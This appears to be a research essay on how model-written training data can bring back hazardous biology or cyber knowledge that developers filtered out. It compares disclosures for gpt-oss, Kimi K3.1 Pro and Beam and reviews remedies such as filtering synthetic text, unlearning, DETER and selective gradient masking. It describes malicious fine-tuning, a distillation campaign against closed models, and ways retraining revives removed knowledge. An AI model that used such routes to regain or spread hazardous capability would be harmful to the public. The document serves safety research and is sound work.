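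Harmless text can, however, teach general skill. A student that reads thousands of worked chemistry problems may learn to plan a series of steps, notice when one is missing and find out why a reaction failed, even if none of the problems mentions dyeing. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training on a stronger model's harmless science answers can raise a model's performance on hazardous tasks.

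This can happen through useful content that is visible in the text, without any hidden signal. A filter for hazardous facts would correctly let that content through.

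## What have developers who filtered their data disclosed about their generators?

To judge whether a generator could have undone the filtering in a released model, an outsider needs to know what the developer removed, at which stage of training, which models generated the data used later, and whether the filter also covered that data. OpenAI, Moonshot AI and Reflection have each released open-weight models and described some filtering of the training data. It is easier to establish what they removed than which models generated the remaining data.

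### gpt-oss

OpenAI said it had removed harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge of biology, from the pretraining data of its gpt-oss models, which it released in August 2025. It said it did this by reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. This statement covers only pretraining, so readers can't tell from it which models wrote the post-training data or whether OpenAI filtered that data in the same way.

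If GPT-4o wrote the data, it could have put back less of the hazardous biology, because its own pretraining used the same filters. A generator pretrained without such filters, or one with web access, could have put back more.

OpenAI relied on more than the filter when it decided to publish the weights. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could through what they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system.

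The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" capability level in both subjects. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models of the time, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

Unlike a description of the training data, a test like this can detect hazardous knowledge however the model acquired it, even from an undisclosed generator. But it can't show how much the filter achieved, because that would require a second gpt-oss with unfiltered pretraining and the same malicious fine-tuning. The model could also use a web browser to look up facts that the filter had removed, so the biology result reflects what it could find as well as what it remembered.

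These results are also out of date. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an open-weight model from Moonshot overtook GPT-6 Astra, a much later OpenAI model than o3, on a general index of capability. We can't judge the risks of models like that from a finding that gpt-oss fell short of o3.

The gpt-oss filters still matter because other developers use gpt-oss to generate training data. The K2 Team, for example, used it to generate K2-Horizon's study guides. If OpenAI's filters worked and post-training did not undo them, those guides are less likely to contain hazardous biology than text from an unfiltered generator. The filters would not reduce hazardous information about cyberattacks, which they did not target.

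### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro three months later. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. Moonshot first offered it through its own services and published the weights in November. The download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters.

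Moonshot filtered cybersecurity data from the later stages of this model's training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot saw the model steadily improve at finding software flaws and writing exploits (programs that use a flaw to take control of a system) as post-training grew. The company traced the rise to security-related text in its general mid-training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding work. Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

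Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without the removal. Its internal test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for K3 and a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek.

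| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% | 19 |

The model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19% when the data was removed, which canceled about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The test may be too small to show that the removal caused this change. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test may contain only 21 tasks, or a small multiple such as 42. If so, the model failed two more tasks out of 21, or four more out of 42, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro is much too large to attribute to chance.

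Whatever the filter's exact effect, most of the ability survived, perhaps partly because the filtering came late in training. K3 already solved a third of the tasks, and the published accounts mention filtering only in mid-training and reinforcement learning. So K3.1 Pro probably learned a good deal about security from pretraining data that had not been filtered for security content.

The test also depends less on memory than an exam like WMDP-Bio does, because the model can see the program's source code and a hint. It must be able to read unfamiliar code, form a theory, test it and try again, and it can learn all of that from ordinary programming.

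Independent scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, fit this explanation, according to Franzen's report. On a test of realistic command-line work, K3.1 Pro scored 67%, compared with 13% for K3. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, K3.1 Pro scored 52%, compared with 47% for K3. K3.1 Pro seems to be far better than K3 at carrying out long tasks without having learned many more facts. Its security scores were also higher, at 95% compared with 58% on one test and 64% compared with 41% on a broader index.

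That independent index ranks the open-weight models differently from Moonshot's own test. K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the index and a version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 57%, but DeepSeek's model did better on Moonshot's test. The index suggests that K3.1 Pro may have been the most capable open-weight model for hacking, even with the security data removed. This doesn't contradict Moonshot's claim, which was about the absolute frontier, including closed models. Maier reports that Moonshot said K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

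Artificial Analysis ran these tests on the hosted model before the weights were released. A search found no independent tests of the downloadable weights' hacking ability or of how quickly retraining restores what the filter removed. Moonshot's unfiltered version gives a rough idea of what an attacker might recover by training on similar security data. By the company's own figures, the gain would be modest at most, on a model that is already capable.

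### Why it matters who wrote Moonshot's data

Moonshot's launch post discusses training data only in its section on security, according to Maier, so it does not identify the generators. A full account of them would have to cover both K3.1 Pro and K3, because K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned. Moonshot published a separate technical report with K3's weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

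The comparison between 81.0% and 90.5% cannot fill this gap, because it measures only the effect of the data that Moonshot identified as security-related and removed. Suppose a generator had also written thousands of debugging exercises that taught the model to spot exploitable mistakes, and Moonshot had classified them as general coding. Both versions of the model would have trained on these exercises, which would raise both scores, so the comparison would not show that the filter had missed them.

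If Moonshot named its generators, outsiders could at least estimate how likely this is. They could test how much information about exploits an open-weight generator can provide and whether it tends to bring up security when asked about ordinary code. They could also check whether its developer filtered its training data. Without the names, they can test only the finished model.

The source of the text also affects what a filter can catch. A company that trains on the answers of a rival's closed model generally receives only text, so in principle it could read and filter everything it received. If it used its own models as teachers, it could also train on their full next-token probabilities, which a text filter can't check. An undisclosed outside generator is therefore not automatically a worse risk than an internal one, but nobody outside the company can tell which risk applies.

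### The distillation allegations

OpenAI and the US government have accused Moonshot of training on American models' outputs without permission. If they are right, Moonshot has a strong reason not to name those models among its generators.

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Fable, an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the accusation and treats K3's uneven test scores as support for it.

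OpenAI made its own allegation on September 30, saying it had disrupted a coordinated effort to collect its models' reasoning and that people working on Moonshot's behalf were responsible for a "core cluster" of the activity. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered no technical evidence linking the activity to Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons". OpenAI also said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply.

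This activity is unlikely to have had much to do with K3, which Moonshot announced in mid-July. OpenAI first noticed the activity at a low level on July 1, and saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, after the announcement. If the outputs went into any released Kimi model, it was more likely K3.1 Pro, but no public evidence shows that they did.

The text could have mattered even if there was little of it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of those 16,000 prompts produced 10,000 tokens of reasoning, for a total of 160 million tokens. That is a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus but a useful amount for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's comparison of reasoning traces with summaries also suggests that student models learn more about defensive security work from exact traces.

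As Moonshot's competitor, OpenAI has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the US government has a strategic one. The allegations may still be true, but the public evidence doesn't establish which models generated Moonshot's training data, so a judgment about K3.1 Pro's filtering should not treat that question as settled.

### Did distillation make Kimi K3 worse at exploits?

If Moonshot did train on Claude's outputs, doing so may have weakened K3's hacking ability. The argument for this starts from a joint test of K3 by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which NIST published on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

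One part of the assessment used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working exploit. The tasks cover 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The leading US models scored 76.2% on average, K3 scored 32.2%, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder. The US models could run any code they chose in 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 could not do so in any.

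In the other part, the models attacked a simulated company network along a 32-step path. NIST reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole path once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task.

K3 scored close to the best closed models on general tests, and The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why it did worse on exploits. Anthropic runs classifiers that block advanced requests about offensive hacking, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little exploit development. A model trained on those answers would match Claude in general work but fall behind on exploits. The two institutes had also switched off the US models' external safeguards for the test, so they measured abilities that ordinary users, and anyone collecting outputs,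 could rarely reach.

If this is right, a generator's safeguards can filter its students' training data even when the students' developers didn't intend it. The choice of generator would also matter a great deal, because a closed model behind classifiers would pass on less hazardous knowledge than an equally capable open-weight model, whose user can switch the safeguards off.

The evidence for this reading is thin, however. The Decoder's later article on K3's weights reports that K3 also lagged far behind the leading models in mathematics, even though nobody blocks questions about mathematics. A general tendency to do better on popular tests than on harder or less familiar ones would explain both weaknesses. K3's cybersecurity scores also fit a wider trend. GLM-5.2 did even worse than K3 on exploits, and Chinese models as a group have trailed American ones in cybersecurity since at least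 early 2025.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. Its weakness was in vulnerability research, where it showed relevant skills but did not turn them into a demonstrated security impact. Either missing examples of exploit development or a lack of practice could explain this.

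The weakness did not last in K3.1 Pro. Within three months, more post-training raised the score on Moonshot's internal test from 33.3% to at least 81.0%. The internal test and ExploitBench use different software, so their scores aren't comparable, but both require a working exploit for full success. If a lack of exploit examples held K3 back, Moonshot overcame most of the problem with general training on code and long tasks. A developer therefore can't count on a guarded generator to keep a skill out of its student. The generator may delay the student's learning of exploits, but the student can still learn them through practice.

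Reinforcement learning is especially likely to restore a skill that filtering removed, because no other model has to supply an example. A developer who wants to limit that skill has to examine the tasks and the scoring as well as the text. Moonshot did this when it removed security tasks from reinforcement learning.

### Beam

Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model with about 501 billion parameters, in November 2026. Unlike Kimi's developer, Reflection has identified the teachers it used at the end of training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection filtered "harmful content" from pretraining, but its safety filter covered personal data and sexual content, not hazardous knowledge. Beam therefore offers little evidence about whether the effects of filtering out such knowledge last.

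Science, engineering and mathematics made up 24% of Beam's 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens, and the model trained on that material 2.1 times on average. Reflection found that a standard set of quality filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical web text it wanted, so it designed separate filters to keep that text. A filter for hazardous knowledge would therefore have had a great deal of specialist text to examine, and the model would typically have trained more than once on any document the filter missed.

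Reflection used on-policy distillation to merge two specialized models, one for carrying out tasks and the other for responding safely. It built both models itself, so no other company's model could pass on knowledge directly in this step.

Knowing that a developer trained its own teacher models doesn't establish where their knowledge came from unless one also knows what data they were trained on. If that data already included text from an outside generator, the teachers would have learned from it and could pass on what they learned.

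Reflection justifies releasing Beam by its assessment of the model's risk, not by filtering. It rates that risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offense and loss of control, meaning that Beam does not materially expand the threats people face compared with similar open-weight models. Reflection also reports that, in its own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, but someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

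OpenAI, Moonshot and Reflection each justified their releases partly by comparing their models with existing ones. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 and other open-weight models, Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with closed models several months old, and Reflection compared Beam with similar open-weight models. This is a reasonable way to estimate the extra harm from one release. But it gives little evidence of whether hazardous knowledge stayed out of the model, and the standard gets easier to meet each time another developer releases a more capable model.

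### How the disclosures compare

NVIDIA and the K2 Team disclose much more about their generators, naming the main models that wrote their synthetic data. But the checks they describe mostly concern quality, so readers can't infer that anyone screened the text for hazardous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues covered more of the later training data, because they also filtered the mid-training data for their Deep Ignorance models. But those are small research models that had no post-training.

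| Model | What the developer removed | Stage | Who wrote the later data | Was that data filtered for hazards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material | Pretraining | Unclear | Unclear |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Security data | Mid-training and reinforcement learning | Not named in the launch post | For security, but unclear how well for model-written text |
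| Beam | Personal data and sexual content | Pretraining | Reflection's own teachers in the final merge, otherwise unclear | Unclear |
| Deep Ignorance, strong filter | Biology related to threats | Pretraining and mid-training | Unclear | Yes, in mid-training |

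## How can a developer bring the generators under the filter?

A developer can filter the text that generators write, limit what they write about, or choose generators that lack the hazardous knowledge. The developer can also train the student in a way that makes it learn less from any hazardous text that remains, and test for the removed knowledge during training. Each remedy still leaves some ways for the knowledge to return, and most of the evidence comes from research models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

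### Filtering synthetic text

The simplest remedy is to run the filter on model-written text before adding it to the training data. This can catch direct restatements, facts that a generator adds while rewriting, and steps spelled out in reasoning traces. It can't catch individually harmless documents that together convey hazardous knowledge, or anything transferred through next-token probabilities.

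Filtering takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues used about 0.25% of their training compute to run the blocklist and classifier over 550 billion tokens, or roughly 140 million operations per token. A generator with 3 billion active parameters needs about 6 billion operations to write a token, so filtering its output the same way would add about 2% to the compute needed to produce it. Sending every document to the classifier, including those the blocklist clears, would add about 13%.

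Knowing how much the filter catches is harder. The 98% recall that O'Brien and colleagues measured is a poor guide, even though models wrote about two thirds of the hazardous documents in their main test. Those documents were rewrites of scientific papers and probably kept most of the technical terms. A reasoning trace written from memory might contain few of those terms.

A developer therefore needs to measure recall on text that its own generators produce from its own prompts. For each format, it could have the generator write 300 passages on the proxy subject, ask experts to confirm that the passages contain the knowledge, and count how many the filter flags. If the filter flags all 300, the developer can be about 95% confident that recall on such text is above 99%, because a filter with 99% recall would flag all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

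Reading a random sample of the text that passes the filter is much less informative. In the invented calculation earlier, 0.005% of the synthetic text was hazardous, and the filter caught 90% of that hazardous text. If all documents were the same length, about one in 200,000 of those that passed would be hazardous, so someone who read 10,000 of them would most likely find none.

Long traces may need a filter that scores individual passages or tokens. Labeling every token by hand would be impractical, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that token classifiers worked almost as well when trained on labels for whole sentences or documents. It also warns that such classifiers recognize text about a subject, which is not always the text that improves a model's ability in that subject.

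### Using unfiltered models to build the filter

Some uses of an unfiltered model are harmless and may be needed to build a good filter. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to draft their blocklist and then to check that each term was relevant to biological risk. Its judgments of about 75,000 web pages also helped train and test the classifier. For the token-level experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 labeled web documents as medical or non-medical.

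The students never trained on what these models wrote, and a decision to keep or discard a document only changes which documents a student sees. The danger would return if someone later added the models' text, particularly the rewritten papers and test passages, to a training set. A developer should therefore store that text separately and exclude it by name.

### The cost to useful biology

A strict filter may remove a lot of good science. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' tests, 56% of the documents the blocklist flagged were harmless. Their published terms include "bioinformatics" and "taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that ordinary laboratories use to copy DNA. Under the stricter rule, two such terms are enough to exclude a document. A set of synthetic biology textbooks would probably lose a much larger share of its text than the roughly 8% the web crawl lost.

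The developer can replace the removed text with harmless text on nearby subjects. O'Brien and colleagues did this in their weakly filtered mid-training data. To keep the amount of science about the same, they used documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This may be why the resulting model matched the unfiltered one on MMLU while the strongly filtered model fell slightly behind, although the weak filter also removed fewer documents.

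Replacement should be easier with synthetic data, because the developer can generate more text on, say, plant genetics. That text needs filtering too, or it could bring back what the filter removed. Damage to a small specialty can also go undetected on a general exam. And replacement doesn't help a vaccine researcher who needs the removed material itself, which is a drawback of filtering.

### Limiting requests and additions

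A developer can stop generators from writing some hazardous text in the first place. If a list of topics guides the writing of synthetic textbooks, the developer can delete the hazardous topics. If software looks for gaps in coverage, the developer can set it to leave the hazardous ones unfilled. These limits take little effort. They mainly keep a generator from writing about a removed subject directly, but they also make it less likely to supply and connect the fragments of that subject.

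When a model rewrites pages, the developer can ask it only to rephrase them, then have another model check every claim in the result against the source. This check has to reject any document containing a claim that the source doesn't support, whereas Yu and Xiong's check is for lost points.

This requires at least one more model call per document and discards useful additions along with hazardous ones. Instructions alone are not enough, because generators sometimes add material that nobody requested. The method also doesn't suit reasoning traces, because their value lies in supplying steps missing from the source. For traces, the developer can limit the subjects, for example by asking an unfiltered generator for traces on algebra but not virology. In distillation on probabilities, the developer can limit only the contexts for which the teacher supplies probabilities.

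### Using a filtered generator

A generator that never learned the hazardous facts can't restate them, add them to a rewrite or reveal them in its output probabilities. Training the generator on filtered data blocks more ways for the facts to return than checking the synthetic text does. The generator could still combine harmless fragments into hazardous information or teach general skills, and it could look up the missing facts if the developer gave it a search tool.

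The main cost is training a second capable model. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs used a compute contract worth $476,000, and the resulting models are too weak to write good training data. A developer could save money by reusing an existing filtered model. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a candidate for biology, but not for cybersecurity. The developer could also use the filtered generator only for biology and chemistry, and unfiltered ones for mathematics and code, since nobody has shown that specific technical facts can pass from one model to another through ordinary text on unrelated subjects.

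A filtered generator may also make more scientific mistakes on topics close to the removed subject, and a student trained on its text would learn them. The filtered models in the token-level experiments often answered medical questions with fluent nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Training the generator to refuse such questions would help, but how much may depend on the filter. After refusal training, the model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

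As with Reflection's teachers for Beam, the developer must also know whether the filtered generator itself learned from an unfiltered model's text.

### Using a generator that suppresses the subject

Instead of training a new generator, a developer can use unlearning to stop an existing one from expressing the hazardous knowledge. The Korean and arithmetic experiments suggest that a new student taught by such a generator mostly learns what the generator expresses, not what remains hidden in its weights. If this also holds for hazardous facts, suppression blocks the same routes to the student as a filtered generator would, including the generator's output probabilities, and takes much less compute.

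Suppression has to work on every kind of prompt the developer uses, but unlearned models sometimes still output the knowledge that unlearning targeted when someone rephrases a question. Refusal training is a poor substitute, because a generator's reasoning can include the hazardous facts before the refusal.

Later training can also revive suppressed knowledge, which matters because developers often fine-tune a generator to write in a particular format. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr on school mathematics problems. The model had already undergone RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activations on a chosen subject. The fine-tuning raised its score on the fill-in version of WMDP-Bio from 28.1% to 36.3%, although the problems had nothing to do with biology.

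### Passing safety from one model to another

Shang and colleagues looked for a way to reuse safety that a model had acquired in pretraining. Their main teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had rewritten unsafe web pages as safer text, refusals and educational articles before training on the rewritten versions. The student was an ordinary model of the same size.

The successful method was on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities on the student's own text. After distillation, Shang and colleagues fine-tuned the student on the mathematics problems and tested it on harmful requests. It complied with 5.2% of them, compared with 14.2% for a student that had received only ordinary safety training and 0.8% for the teacher. When distillation used the teacher's text instead, the student complied with 15.5%, so that version gave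 no lasting protection.

The method also worked for larger students from another model family, but less well. The 8-billion-parameter student's compliance was 11.9% after the mathematics training, compared with 16.7% after ordinary safety training. In a separate test on the smaller student, the advantage disappeared when at least a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful.

These results concern willingness to help, but Shang and colleagues also tried to transfer a teacher's lack of knowledge to a student. The teacher was a filtered Deep Ignorance model, and the student was Zephyr, which already had the biology knowledge. The table shows fill-in scores on WMDP-Bio before and after the mathematics training; guessing scores 25%. The last column shows the average score on four general tests before that training.

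| Model | Biology, before | Biology, after | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | 24.6% | 25.2% | 42.2% |
| Zephyr after RMU | 28.1% | 36.3% | 56.9% |
| Zephyr taught by the filtered model | 31.3% | 32.0% | 51.4% |

Zephyr kept more biology knowledge after distillation than after RMU, but it regained much less of what it had lost. One weak filtered model might therefore help a developer suppress a subject in several stronger generators, which would reduce the need to train a second capable model from scratch. However, distillation also reduced Zephyr's general ability. The distilled model scored 17.9% on the mathematics test, compared with 32.5% for the RMU model, which is a serious drawback in a generator meant to write worked problems.

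Shang and colleagues retrained these models only on mathematics, so the test doesn't show how quickly retraining on biology papers would restore the knowledge, or whether the distilled model would leak it into training data written for someone else.

### Making the student harder to teach

Some hazardous text will get past any filter. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tried to make models learn more slowly from such text by training them against the removed subject. It used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters.

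A classifier ranked the pretraining documents by medical content. Glarou and Jaggi removed the highest-ranked documents, up to 20% of all tokens, and kept the most medical quarter of that text for a different use. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step designed to make the model worse at predicting it. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

ordinary: *w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(retained text)

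suppression: *w* ← *w* + *c*η∇*L*(removed text),

where *w* is the model's weights, *L* its prediction error, ∇*L* the direction in which that error rises fastest, η the step size and *c* the strength of suppression. The ordinary steps keep repairing general ability while the suppression steps push medical predictions away from the right answers.

Glarou and Jaggi then retrained the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The results for the largest model size were as follows:

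| Method | Medical tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

The advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1.03 billion. General ability declined little. Ability in biology declined somewhat more than under filtering alone, which is unsurprising because biology is the subject closest to medicine. The training software had to keep separate records of past updates for the two kinds of step, because sharing them severely damaged ability in biology.

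In principle, DETER works against hazardous knowledge learned from any kind of text, including restatements and traces. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the largest model saw in pretraining. In the invented calculation, 5 million hazardous tokens remained in the synthetic text after filtering. A model would probably learn less from these tokens scattered among a trillion others than from the same number in a concentrated attack, and a developer could continue the suppression steps through mid-training. Glarou and Jaggi tested neither scattered hazardous tokens nor continued suppression. On medical exam questions, DETER's lead over token filtering had disappeared by the end of their longest attacks.

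DETER also misses whatever the filter misses, because the same classifier selects the documents to train against. If it fails to flag hazardous knowledge in a chatty dialogue, the dialogue stays in the training data and is never used in a suppression step. Flagging a harmless document by mistake harms the model twice, since the document is removed from the training data and the model is then trained against it.

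### Giving hazardous knowledge a removable place

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) is designed to work with imperfect labels. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used it to reserve a small part of a model for the unwanted subject, then deleted that part after training.

Documents labeled as unwanted can change only the reserved part of the model. When the model trains on documents labeled as safe, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest learns to work without it. Unlabeled documents can change the whole model, but once the reserved part has begun to handle the unwanted subject, unlabeled documents on that subject mostly change that part, and what the model learns from them largely disappears when that part is deleted.

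Shilov and colleagues measured this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it for the model to learn from. This share stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and was lower in larger models.

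They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, using SGTM to remove its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 85 million after filtering out biology articles and 13 million after RMU. A broader filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science did as well as SGTM, but the model lost knowledge of those subjects too. SGTM made general learning about 5% to 6% less efficient.

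SGTM could suit synthetic data, because a developer could label the clearest cases and leave doubtful text unlabeled. But the Spanish result may overstate how well it would work. The unlabeled stories were chosen at random, so they closely resembled the labeled ones, whereas the synthetic text a filter misses is likely to share an unfamiliar format. If the model processes a chatty explanation in a different place from a scientific paper, the explanation's content could survive the deletion. The errors in the Wikipedia labels were more natural, but every document was an encyclopedia article, so that test didn't cover unfamiliar formats either.

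The deletion should also come after training on the last synthetic dataset, or later text could teach the remaining weights the hazardous knowledge directly. Before the deletion, the developer has a model with the full knowledge, which it could offer to vetted researchers. The developer needs to protect that version carefully, since releasing it by mistake would expose the knowledge the deletion was meant to remove. Like filtering, SGTM probably can't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt.

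### Testing after every stage

A developer can save a copy of the model before and after each training stage and test both copies for proxy knowledge. Comparing the results can reveal a leak through any route, including probabilities and harmless fragments, but doesn't prevent one.

Fill-in questions suit this purpose better than multiple choice, where practice with the format can raise scores. Glarou and Jaggi also measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer, which can rise while the model's accuracy is still near chance.

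As a further check, a developer could retrain a copy of the model on the filtered subject after each stage. If the copy relearned the subject much faster than the previous stage's copy did, the new data might have restored knowledge that the model's answers don't yet show. O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs took about 17 hours on two GPUs, a tiny fraction of the time needed to train the model. Relearning speed also depends on how the weights are arranged, so a change would be a reason to investigate, not proof of a leak.

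Finding the source takes more work. Suppose mid-training uses five synthetic datasets, and the fill-in score rises from 25% to 31%. The developer can repeat the stage five times, leaving out a different dataset each time. If the score stays at 25% only when the chemistry problems are missing, they are the likely source. If two datasets contain the same knowledge, the score will still rise when either one is left out, so the developer would also need to run the stage with each dataset alone.

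These repeats would take less compute with smaller models or shorter runs, but the resulting models might not learn what the full model learned. Once the developer finds the dataset responsible, the safest course is to return to the copy of the model saved before the training stage that used it and retrain without it, rather than rely on unlearning.

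## What must a safety claim based on filtering show?

A filtering-based safety claim is a developer's claim that a model is safe to release, in whole or part, because hazardous data was kept out of its training. Developers usually make the claim in a sentence or two, without explaining how the filtering makes the model safe. Engineers in other fields write out this reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues hope that work like theirs will help developers of closed models build safety cases on inability, the argument that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm. For open-weight models, they call filtering useful but "not unbreakable".

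### The usual claim, step by step

For an open-weight model, the full argument would run roughly as follows:

1. The developer removed nearly all the hazardous text from the data it collected.
2. The model did not learn the hazardous knowledge from anything else it trained on. *(An unfiltered generator breaks this premise.)*
3. The model cannot work the knowledge out from the harmless text that remains.
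4. Without the knowledge in its weights, the model gives an attacker little help, even if it can search the web or read documents.
5. Nobody can cheaply train the knowledge back in.

Therefore the model is safe to release, as far as this kind of attack is concerned.

A developer can filter its web crawl perfectly and still be wrong about the second premise if the model also learned from a generator's textbooks, rewrites, reasoning traces or next-token probabilities. Anyone who thinks of training data as web pages can easily assume this premise without stating it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that filtering can fail if someone adds dual-use knowledge through fine-tuning or while the model is in use. An unfiltered generator can add the same knowledge earlier, while the developer is still building the model.

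The remaining premises are also disputable. The evidence that models cannot infer what a filter removed comes from small models. Retraining restores at least some of the knowledge, and Rosati and colleagues showed that removing information does not by itself guarantee that a model will relearn it slowly. A company that keeps its weights private can mostly ignore the fifth premise unless someone steals the weights.

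### Two ways to repair the claim

A developer can repair the second premise by documenting where the training data came from. This provenance form of the claim has two parts:

- The developer lists every model that shaped the new one. The list includes generators, teachers that supplied probabilities, models that graded answers during reinforcement learning, and any model whose weights served as the starting point.
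- For each model on the list, the developer shows either that it learned only from filtered data, or that a filter with known recall screened its output.

How far back the list must go depends on which of these the developer shows. If a filter screened the generator's text, the list can stop at the generator, because nobody has shown that specific technical facts reach a student model through text that doesn't contain them. If the developer instead relies on the generator lacking the hazardous knowledge, it must also check the models whose outputs trained the generator, and the models whose outputs trained those. Distillation on probabilities always requires this longer search, because a text filter can't check probabilities.

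The measurement form replaces the first three premises with evidence about the finished model:

- The model does no better on tests of the removed knowledge than a model known to lack it.
- The tests cover the knowledge that an attacker would need.
- The testers tried hard enough that a model with the knowledge would have revealed it.

With this form, the developer doesn't need to know how the knowledge might have got in. Neither form supports the fourth or fifth premise, so the developer would still have to test the model with search tools and after retraining.

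### An invented model with two generations of generators

Suppose a developer wants to release an open-weight model called Lark. The developer filtered hazardous biology out of Lark's web data and used Wren, one of its older models, to generate Lark's synthetic training data. Wren had learned partly from Finch, a model that another company sells access to.

| Model | Web data | Model-written data |
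|---|---|---|
| Finch | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Wren | Filtered | 400 billion tokens of textbooks and traces from Finch, unfiltered |
| Lark | Filtered | 2 trillion tokens of text from Wren, then distillation on Wren's probabilities |

The developer truthfully announces that it filtered the web data for both Lark and its generator, Wren. But Finch could have taught hazardous biology to Wren, which could then have taught it to Lark.

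To make a provenance claim, the developer runs its filter over Wren's 2 trillion tokens, and the filter flags 19 million hazardous tokens. In a separate test on passages that Wren wrote for the purpose, the filter caught 95% of the hazardous text, so the original total was probably about 20 million tokens, and about 1 million remain after filtering. The developer can state this figure and argue that it is too small to matter, although nobody has established how much would be too much.

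The filter can't check Wren's probabilities, so the developer has to check Wren's training data. The developer still has the text from Finch, and the filter finds 8 million tokens of hazardous biology in it. Wren trained on all of them, so the provenance claim fails for the last stage of Lark's training. The developer could retrain Wren without those tokens or go back to the version of Lark saved before the distillation.

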